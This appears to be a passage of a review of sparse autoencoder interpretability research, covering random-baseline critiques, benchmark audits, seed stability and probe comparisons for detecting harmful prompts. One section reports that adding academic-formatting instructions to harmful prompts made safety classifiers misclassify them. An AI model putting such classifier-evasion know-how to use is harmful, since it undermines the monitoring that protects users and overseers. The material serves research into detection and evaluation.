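When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, found a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the same direction) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that selects the largest activities across a batch of tokens rather than on each token. The task was possible, since OpenAI's original TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

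A second version of the data had common and rare features, as text does. The most common fired on about 6% of activations and the rarest on about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The gap between 71% and 8% is less mysterious than it looks. The researchers spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features are those that fire on between 2.9% and 6.3% of activations. Their share of all the firing is

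(0.063 − 0.029) / 0.063 ≈ 0.55

An SAE that recovered only these features would capture over half of the activity, and combinations of wrong directions can approximate some of the rest. Finding a rare feature adds little to explained variance. Templeton and colleagues had seen the same bias towards common concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. The artificial features fire independently, while real concepts tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, but in some ways their data is harder than real data. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so the artificial features interfere with each other more. TopK's large advantage also disappeared on a real model, and the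 team concluded that it was an artefact of the simplified set-up. The failure of the other designs could also be partly an artefact.

The team repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. With 20 active latents, BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance, but the features' best matches had an average cosine similarity of only 0.32. TopK explained 90%, and its average similarity was 0.64. So high explained variance does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, even in more realistic data. The 7–9% figure is not an estimate for Claude or Gemma.

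### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues also worked with real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. There is no answer key for these, so they compared fully trained SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder gives every latent a random direction and never changes it. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire and how strongly.
- The frozen encoder has random weights that determine what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the thresholds for firing and the directions used in reconstruction.
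- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets them move, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.

In the paper's headline comparison, the baselines scored about as well as trained SAEs. If the usual measures depended on meaningful latents, a trained SAE should beat all three baselines easily. On automated interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and trained SAEs scored 0.90. On sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a concept such as a person's profession, the baselines scored 0.69 and trained SAEs 0.72. On causal editing, the baselines scored 0.73 and trained SAEs 0.72.

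RAVEL, the causal editing test, copies some latent activations from one word to another. Copying from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, should change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the intended change happens and how often everything else stays the same.

The headline figures don't all come from the same baseline, as the averages over three training runs of the BatchTopK design show.

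| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches a trained SAE on every measure, and the paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is a little strong. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The gaps in probing and editing were often small, though, which is still surprising.

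The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful baseline and the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 10⁻³¹⁵, and infer that the latents can't line up with features. That rules out a close match, but a looser one is easy. A direction *d* at the limit of its range can be written as

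d = 0.8r + 0.6v

where *r* is the random starting direction and *v* is any direction at right angles to it. If *v* is a feature of the model, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature, about thirty times what chance would typically give. This baseline can therefore learn a great deal.

The team's other results suggest that the learned part matters, and that directions need to move only a little for good editing. When the team raised the required similarity to 0.95, which still allows a match of 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. When the directions were fully random and could not move at all, the score was about 0.55.

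The frozen decoder is a cleaner test of whether directions matter, and its probing score of 0.69 is the most damaging result for the measures because its directions are random and it still scores nearly as well as a trained SAE. Karvonen and colleagues had found that the raw coordinates of the residual stream score about 0.65 at the same layer, so an SAE with random directions achieves more than half of a trained SAE's apparent improvement over them. One reason is that a test that picks the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept is likely to find one that fits by chance.

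The frozen encoder did worse. Its probing score was about the same as for raw coordinates, and only around 30% of its BatchTopK latents scored above 0.7 for readability. Probing and readability scores therefore depend much more on when a latent fires than on whether its direction is right.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They propose that anyone introducing a new design also train the three baselines and report the gap on each measure.

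### Testing the benchmarks

SAEBench has become the standard set of tests for SAEs. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind and Samuel Marks of Anthropic helped create it, so the labs now share measures more directly than they did in 2024. In May 2026 Chanin, who also helped create it, published an audit of six of its tests.

Of the six measures, this report has already mentioned readability, causal editing and sparse probing. The fourth, sae-probes, is a larger version of sparse probing that uses 113 sets of labelled examples instead of 5. The last two, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, involve switching latents off. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that fails to separate two attributes, such as profession and gender. It switches off the latents most closely tied to gender and tests whether the classifier gets better at recognising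 professions. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and tests whether the classifiers for other professions still work.

Chanin made two bad copies of one of DeepMind's public Gemma Scope SAEs. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so that a latent for French text might now add the direction for baseball. The other had random weights throughout, with thresholds set to keep L0 the same.

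| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Readability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The shuffled SAE got the same scores as the original for readability and both kinds of probing because these tests never use the directions. This omission is serious because the linear representation hypothesis is a claim about directions. The random SAE did worse on every test, but its scores of 0.74 for probing and 0.69 for readability would seem good to someone who didn't know that random weights could achieve them.

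Causal editing detected both bad copies. A bad SAE is less likely to pass this test than to get a good readability score, although Korznikov and colleagues found that a soft-frozen decoder scores as high on causal editing as a trained one. The test can detect a broken SAE, but it can't show that the latents are the model's own features.

The two tests that switch latents off also detected the bad copies but failed in other ways. Chanin used the artificial data from SynthSAEBench to build a perfect SAE, with the true directions and activities. Spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs. At the standard setting, scores on targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the SAEs recovered the true directions. When the tests switched off 500 latents at a time, scores on both fell as SAEs for Gemma received more training. Chanin recommends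 abandoning both tests.

Sparse probing did better when checked against the known true directions. With four latents per concept, its correlation with the recovery of those directions was 0.76, and its scores were low for features that the SAEs were too small to have learned. With 16 latents, however, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though the average match between its latents and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Tests of readability and causal editing need real language, so Chanin could not check them this way.

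The most reliable of the six was sae-probes. Repeated runs on the same SAE gave almost the same score, and it consistently separated very different designs. But it was poor at separating variants of a single design, and on several other tests, which variant scored best depended on the random start of training. Ordinary sparse probing with one latent was so noisy that a difference of less than about 0.035 between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between trained SAEs and random directions was 0.03, which is below that threshold, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three training runs, which should reduce the noise.

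The audit has the same weakness as other work with artificial data. When Chanin varied the artificial model, the correlation between scores on the spurious correlation removal test and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. This is a good reason to distrust that test, but it also means other tests that do well on one artificial data set might do badly on another. The shuffled SAE result doesn't have this problem because it comes from a real language model.

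### What three labs could show by passing

The three labs' good reconstructions from few active latents showed that SAEs compress activations efficiently. Reconstruction error is the steadiest of the measures Chanin examined, so the labs were probably right about which designs reconstructed best. High readability scores showed that, for many latents, a short description predicts when the latent fires, which is not true of latents trained on noise. Neither good reconstruction nor high readability shows that the language model learned the concepts described, or that the latents' directions match the model's features.

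More labs could not have made up for this. Suppose that latents which don't match features would still pass a readability test 90% of the time. Even if the three labs' errors were completely independent, three passes would raise a starting probability of 0.5 only to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9³) = 0.58

With a pass rate of 30%, the figure would be 0.97, so independence is worth little when the test is too easy.

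OpenAI's own measures are not clearly better at telling real features from random ones. Its classification measure keeps only the best latent for each task, which gives an SAE with many latents more chances to match a task by luck. Its token-pattern explanations are well suited to the same kind of single-token latents that Heap and colleagues found in random models. Ablation sparsity looks more promising because it measures a latent's effects rather than when it fires, but none of these studies tested it on a random baseline.

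The strongest evidence from 2024 came from individual latents, such as Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge and code-error latents, rather than from benchmark scores. A latent that follows a single token could not behave as these do, and a random network would have no basis for connecting a photograph of the bridge with a Japanese sentence about it. These cases are good evidence that some latents track concepts the model has learned. But they are a few examples chosen from millions, so we can infer little from them about the typical latent.

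These criticisms also largely don't apply to steering. Steering adds a latent's direction to the activations, so it would fail if someone shuffled the directions, whereas a readability score would stay the same. Anthropic's steering experiments are therefore better evidence about directions than any readability score. They still don't show that a latent is one of the model's own units, since a soft-frozen decoder can edit facts as well as a trained SAE even though its directions stay close to their random starting points. The obvious control would be to repeat the Golden Gate Bridge experiment with partly random SAEs and see how many can also make a model claim to be a bridge. Korznikov and colleagues did not try this kind of steering, and Chanin left a general steering benchmark out of the audit because it was not specific to SAEs.

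## Whether separately trained autoencoders find the same features

The three labs agreed that SAEs produce readable latents, but each had its own list of latents, and no one could check whether the lists matched. Comparing lists is a useful test because it doesn't require knowing a model's true features. If an SAE finds those features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too, whatever its random initialization. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, treat this agreement between runs as a prerequisite for finding the true features. Agreement isn't sufficient, since two SAEs trained the same way could make the same mistakes.

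### How to match two SAEs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 17 in one SAE has no connection with latent 17 in another. Researchers match latents across the two SAEs, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The simplest method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, but several latents can then share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

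Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The nearest-neighbour method pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because their similarities add up to 1.65, compared with 1.0 for the other one-to-one pairing.

The choice of method seems to matter little in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got almost the same set of matched latents.

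Researchers then count a pair as a match if its similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7, which is an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small typically have a similarity of about 0.03, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. But two directions with that similarity can still differ substantially, since only about half of the squared length of one lies along the other.

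### Why the labs' lists were not comparable

Cosine similarity is only meaningful for directions in the same space, and Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2 each have their own activation space. Researchers can instead compare latents from two models by running the same text through both and correlating the latents' activity. This requires access to both models, and Sonnet and GPT-4 were closed. The companies' models also divide text into tokens differently, so the latents' activity doesn't line up token by token.

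The layers differed too, since Anthropic's SAEs were trained on a middle layer of Sonnet and OpenAI's on a much later layer of GPT-4. Even if someone had obtained all three lists of features, any disagreement between them could have come from the language model, the layer or the size of the SAE. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers had to hold these fixed, which they could do only on smaller or open models.

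### Early signs of agreement

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained two one-layer language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained an SAE on each. They matched each latent in one SAE to the latent in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with it. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. They took this as evidence that the latents were "real", or at least reproducible.

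The neuron comparison slightly favors the SAEs, because each latent had 4,096 possible partners and each neuron had only 512. Because the two language models had the same design and training data, Bricken and colleagues called this "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for".

Latents that fired together also didn't always have the same effects. The activity of the two models' latents for Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores of possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Much of this difference came from tokens that were implausible anyway. When the researchers concentrated on the tokens that actually came next, latents with similar activity mostly had similar effects.

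In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found more agreement on GPT-2 small, where standard SAEs with an L1 penalty learned similar directions from different seeds. But SAEs trained only to preserve the language model's predictions learned very different directions from seed to seed, so many different dictionaries can evidently preserve those predictions.

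### Same data, different seed

The early agreement depended on the kind of SAE and its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as shared only if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same partner by encoder weights and by decoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

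On Pythia-160M, two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, are readable. One orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments inside longer words. Shared latents had better explanations on average, but a readable latent could easily be missing from another training run.

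Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while using more latents or letting more of them be active at once reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty also overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs with similar sparsity.

Gerasimov and colleagues later measured the effect of the design in more detail. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. These are their results for SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2:

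| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

These are the basic designs that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI used in 2024. Anthropic's older design was the most reproducible, while the other two improved reconstruction but agreed less between runs. If overlap keeps falling as SAEs grow, OpenAI would probably have found a substantially different set of features if it had retrained its 16-million-latent SAE with a new seed.

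The share of features that recur across separately trained SAEs depends heavily on the training recipe. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and found that 64% of latents recurred in all three of their runs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found matches for fewer than 10% of latents at a threshold of 0.7, using the same model and about the same layer. Their SAEs had twice as many latents, but training length could also account for much of a gap this size. Lim and colleagues found that 15% of the latents they classified were stable after 50 million training tokens, and 76% after a billion.

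Agreement can also come from a shared starting point. DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so similarities between those SAEs are weak evidence that the method is stable. Archetypal SAEs were designed to be more consistent, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their apparent gain to starting the runs from the same initial weights.

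### Which latents come back

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs to test whether the unstable latents are just noise. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. Most reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The researchers switched off a random set of stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable latents firing less often. Removing the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more.

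Stable and unstable latents also responded to different kinds of text. Unstable latents tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automated explanations of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations of unstable latents and 32% of those of stable latents.

The best evidence that stable latents reflect something in the language model comes from a control experiment in which Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents still got good explanations, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Recurrence therefore depended on what GPT-2 had learned, which readability scores did not detect.

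Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable latents are different ways of describing the same region of activation space. For example, suppose a language model uses a three-dimensional region, and one SAE has latents along three perpendicular axes in it. Another SAE might have a latent that points equally along all three. Its cosine similarity with each axis is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it has no match at a threshold of 0.7. But the first SAE can reproduce that direction exactly by combining its three latents.

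They tested this on artificial data with 80 features spread through a 32-dimensional space and another 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. The unstable latents in GPT-2 were also concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and those dimensions were similar from run to run.

This shows that the explanation could work, but the GPT-2 evidence is less specific than the phrase "reproducible subspace" suggests. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

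If a shared region is crowded with latents, a stable latent might also have passed the 0.7 threshold just by being near its match, even if the two track different things. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, while for the next-best match it was at most 0.03, so the matches appear to be genuine. Latents with close neighbours in their own SAE were also more likely to recur, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

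### Similar arrangements in different models

Two SAEs might learn different latents but arrange them similarly. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this in pairs of open language models. They paired the latents whose activity was most strongly correlated on the same text, then compared the geometry of the paired directions. One of their measures finds the combinations of dimensions that best line up the two sets and averages the resulting correlations. Rotating either set doesn't change the result, so the two models don't need to share a space.

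The score was 0.70 between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same latents. A stricter comparison of the distances between latents gave only 0.195, though random pairings again scored close to zero. Groups of latents for a single subject, such as emotions or the calendar, often matched well.

These scores typically cover only about 20% of the latent pairs, because Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common and cases where several latents had the same partner. The two models being compared also had to use the same tokenizer, and the main comparisons were within one developer's family of models. The results are good evidence that related models organise some concepts in similar ways, but they provide little evidence about the removed pairs or about Claude and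 GPT-4.

### Feature splitting

Changing the size of an SAE changes its latents. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in their smallest SAE. A larger one had three: one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text. They called this feature splitting. The San Francisco latent in Claude 3 Sonnet also split, into two and then eleven, as the SAE grew.

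Splitting need not be a problem if, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, an SAE of unlimited size would find an idealised set of features and smaller SAEs give a coarser summary of it. On this view, the single San Francisco latent summarises several features in that set.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The co-authors included Lee Sharkey and Neel Nanda, who had both helped to develop the method.

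One test of completeness added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there and could be swapped with its counterparts. Both kinds were common. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest latents in an SAE half its size had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE therefore missed some features entirely, in addition to representing others more coarsely.

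Larger SAEs had a different fault. Some of their latents each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as if the larger SAE had merged them. The sparsity penalty encourages this merging. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. For a blue square, two separate latents give an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent pointing midway between them needs an activation of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a large SAE might learn nine combinations instead of the six basic concepts.

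Leask and colleagues then trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, to see whether they could be broken down further. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

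The meta-SAE experiment shows that many latents can be broken down into parts, but not that the model builds them from those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and it is itself an SAE, with the same bias toward short descriptions. Bricken and colleagues had also expected related features to have similar directions, because they have similar effects on the model's output. A model could therefore have its own Einstein feature that lies close to those for science and Germany without being built from them.

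The seed experiments also count against the idea of an idealised set. If larger SAEs came closer to that set, they should agree more across seeds than smaller ones do, but Paulo and Belrose found that they agree less. Insufficient training might explain some of the disagreement, since a larger SAE has more rare latents to learn. It can't easily explain all of it, because when Gerasimov and colleagues trained an SAE of fixed size on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

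### No true dictionary, or several good ones?

These results refute the claim that one run of an SAE finds a single true dictionary of features. They can also be read as refuting the claim that such a dictionary exists. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a universal list of the features a model uses.

But differences between SAEs don't show that there are no true features to find. SAE training can reach many different solutions, and one of them could still be right. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data built from a true list of features, and the SAEs still differed on part of that list.

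The other reading is that one underlying structure has several valid descriptions. This can happen even with a fixed dictionary. In the worked example with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1.3, 1.5) is 1.3 of the first plus 1.5 of the second. It is also 0.175 of the first plus 1.875 of the third. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents. Nelson and colleagues proved that this can happen across a whole SAE, so that two encoders with the same dictionary and equal accuracy activate different latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, attributes this ambiguity to dictionaries whose directions are too similar, which it considers probably unavoidable in language models.

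The second reading fits the evidence better, at least for the latents that don't recur. It explains why orphans can be readable and why dictionaries trained from different seeds can reconstruct activations about equally well even when their individual latents differ. But it is harder to test, since almost any two dictionaries that reconstruct the same activations will cover much of the same space. It also means giving up much of what the labs had hoped for. If several dictionaries are equally valid, the fact that one of them has no latent for deception is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

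Researchers can make SAEs more consistent, but consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Jedryszek and Crook penalized large weights, which raised the share of strictly shared latents from under 2% to about 35% of those still alive. The penalty also left only about 1,700 of 16,384 latents alive in one SAE, and they suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by pooling latents from several runs and keeping the ones that recurred most, which improved stability with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

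Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task, because no size gives a uniquely correct dictionary. That makes practical performance the main reason to prefer one dictionary to another, or to use an SAE at all.

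## Contests against simpler methods, and DeepMind's change of course

A practical task has a score that doesn't depend on any theory about features. If the task is to flag harmful requests, for example, people have already decided which requests are harmful, and the score measures how well a classifier's output matches their judgments. A classifier built on SAE latents can then be compared directly with one that doesn't use SAEs, which few of the 2024 measures allowed.

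Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, such as recognising a deceptive model, they should already let researchers do something new. An SAE could pass such a test with only a rough approximation of a model's true features, so beating a simpler method doesn't show that its latents are the units the model computes with. An SAE that fails may just be the wrong tool for that particular task. Beating a badly built classifier also proves little, so the value of the result depends on how good the simpler method is.

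The usual opponent is a linear probe. It takes an activation *x* and calculates

w · x + c

where the weights *w* and the offset *c* come from training on labelled examples. A high result means that the concept is probably present. An SAE probe does the same with the latent activities *z* in place of *x*, and usually looks at only a few latents. Most studies score both kinds of probe by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher result than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

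### Anthropic's seven cases

The first contest of this kind at one of the three labs favoured SAEs. Templeton and colleagues took seven latents that had already steered Claude 3 Sonnet successfully and built a rival direction for each. They averaged the model's activations on one or two texts with the latent's concept, then subtracted the average on one or two texts without it. They added the resulting direction to the model's activations, adjusting its strength by hand.

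In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the rival direction steered Claude about as well as the latent. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and errors in code, only the latent worked. The researchers also looked at the text that most strongly activated the rival directions, but they couldn't interpret any of the directions.

The five wins and two draws are less impressive than they look, because the team had picked cases in which the latent was known to work, so it was unlikely to lose. Templeton and colleagues called the comparison qualitative and left a rigorous one to later work. They also pointed out that most applications aren't limited to a couple of examples, and that the simpler method might do as well or better with more. They did show that an SAE, once trained, can save the trouble of collecting examples.

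### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported a comparison of SAE probes and linear probes at detecting harmful user requests, whether or not the model went on to refuse them. They had expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, but not to beat linear probes on familiar ones, because a linear probe learns directly from the labels.

The reasoning was that a linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. A probe limited to a few latents is less able to do this. If those latents stand for concepts such as danger or violence, the probe should rely on what makes a request harmful, which shouldn't change between sets of prompts.

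The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from different sources for the out-of-distribution test. They disguised some harmful requests. They made other prompts harmless by adding instructions, such as to count only the words, while leaving the original text unchanged, however alarming. The test used kinds of alteration that were absent from the training data.

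The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training prompts. SAE probes with around 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind but, contrary to the prediction, were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues wondered whether the public SAEs for the chat model had missed concepts specific to conversations, because DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. They tried training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the old ones. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

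Another experiment separated the effect of using few latents from the effect of the SAE itself. The team trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents involved. On training prompts, these probes scored almost as well as probes on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 below the original probe's 0.999, which means they misordered about one pair in twenty instead of one in a thousand. The SAE evidently failed to reconstruct some of the information that the original probe relied on.

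### Why the linear probe won

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations and suspect that several of them are partly right. The first is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, even for a model whose concepts an SAE has captured perfectly. Suppose that the direction a probe needs is an equal mixture of 100 perpendicular latent directions. The best direction that a probe can build from *k* of them has a cosine similarity with the right one of

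√(k/100)

which is 0.1 for one latent and about 0.45 for 20. A probe like this might sort familiar prompts well and fail when the mixture of clues changes. The label may also be fuzzy, since it depends on the values of whoever wrote the data set's rules, though it is then surprising that a linear probe generalises so well.

The second explanation is that the relevant concepts are simple but the SAE has learned them badly. The third is that the SAE has missed some of them, so the probe has to use nearby latents instead. Better SAEs could solve both problems. The fourth is that the SAE represents accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, so training a probe doesn't favor the meaningful latents. In that case, researchers could improve SAE probes by removing latents that look irrelevant.

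The team had already tried the last remedy to some extent, by using its SAEs to clean the data. Early on, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers realised that some of their harmless prompts were questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well based on punctuation. They removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes, which helped the linear probe as well as the SAE probes. The final scores therefore understate what the SAEs contributed, although the team thought it might have found the flaws in other ways with more time.

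Smith and colleagues also lost confidence in their original argument, and said they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. If a perfect SAE might also have lost to the probe, the result is weak evidence that the latents fail to match the model's concepts. It is better evidence about the usefulness of SAEs, because anyone who wants to detect harmful requests now has good reason to start with a linear probe, which takes little compute to train and run.

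### More tests of detection

Anthropic had reported a better result for SAE probes in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They added biology text to the SAE's training data. On a test set translated into other languages and encodings, the classifier that used SAE latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one that used raw activations. But on prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better.

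The team got its best results on machine-written prompts by recording each latent's highest activity in the prompt. It also inspected the latents and found that its classifiers treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. Adding such instructions to harmful prompts made both kinds of classifier misclassify them. The researchers asked readers to treat the work as preliminary and said raw activations may be preferable when performance matters most.

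Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested SAE probes on a much wider range of tasks. They collected 113 labelled datasets for tasks such as predicting whether a headline was on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their experiments used Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs.

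They tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had other methods. For each task they trained five kinds of standard classifier on the activations, chose the one that did best on validation data, and measured its AUC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly because some of those probes did worse on the test data than the classifiers they replaced.

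Kantamneni and colleagues didn't expect SAEs to help much under such easy conditions, so they made the tasks harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested probes on altered prompts. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions.

One latent shows why SAE probes can fail on altered data. It detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent, by contrast, responded in several languages. A user can't tell from a readable label such as "mentions of living rooms" whether a latent will respond in other languages.

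The study also offers two explanations for why Anthropic's result was better. The first is that Anthropic's single data set, which wasn't public, could by chance be one of the few that favor SAE probes. These probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the study's tasks when both used the last token of the prompt. The second is that Anthropic used a weak baseline. It took the highest value of each raw coordinate across the prompt, as it did for latents, but a raw coordinate has no meaning of its own, so its highest value isn't informative.

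Kantamneni and colleagues checked the second explanation on 60 of their tasks. When SAE probes used each latent's highest activation and the baselines used only the last token, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%. The researchers then gave the baselines a probe that learns which tokens to weight most, and the win rate fell to 8.7%. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that this kind of probe might improve both methods. The result doesn't fully explain Bricken and colleagues' 0.96, since nobody has run the stronger baseline on their data, but it makes the SAE advantage much less convincing.

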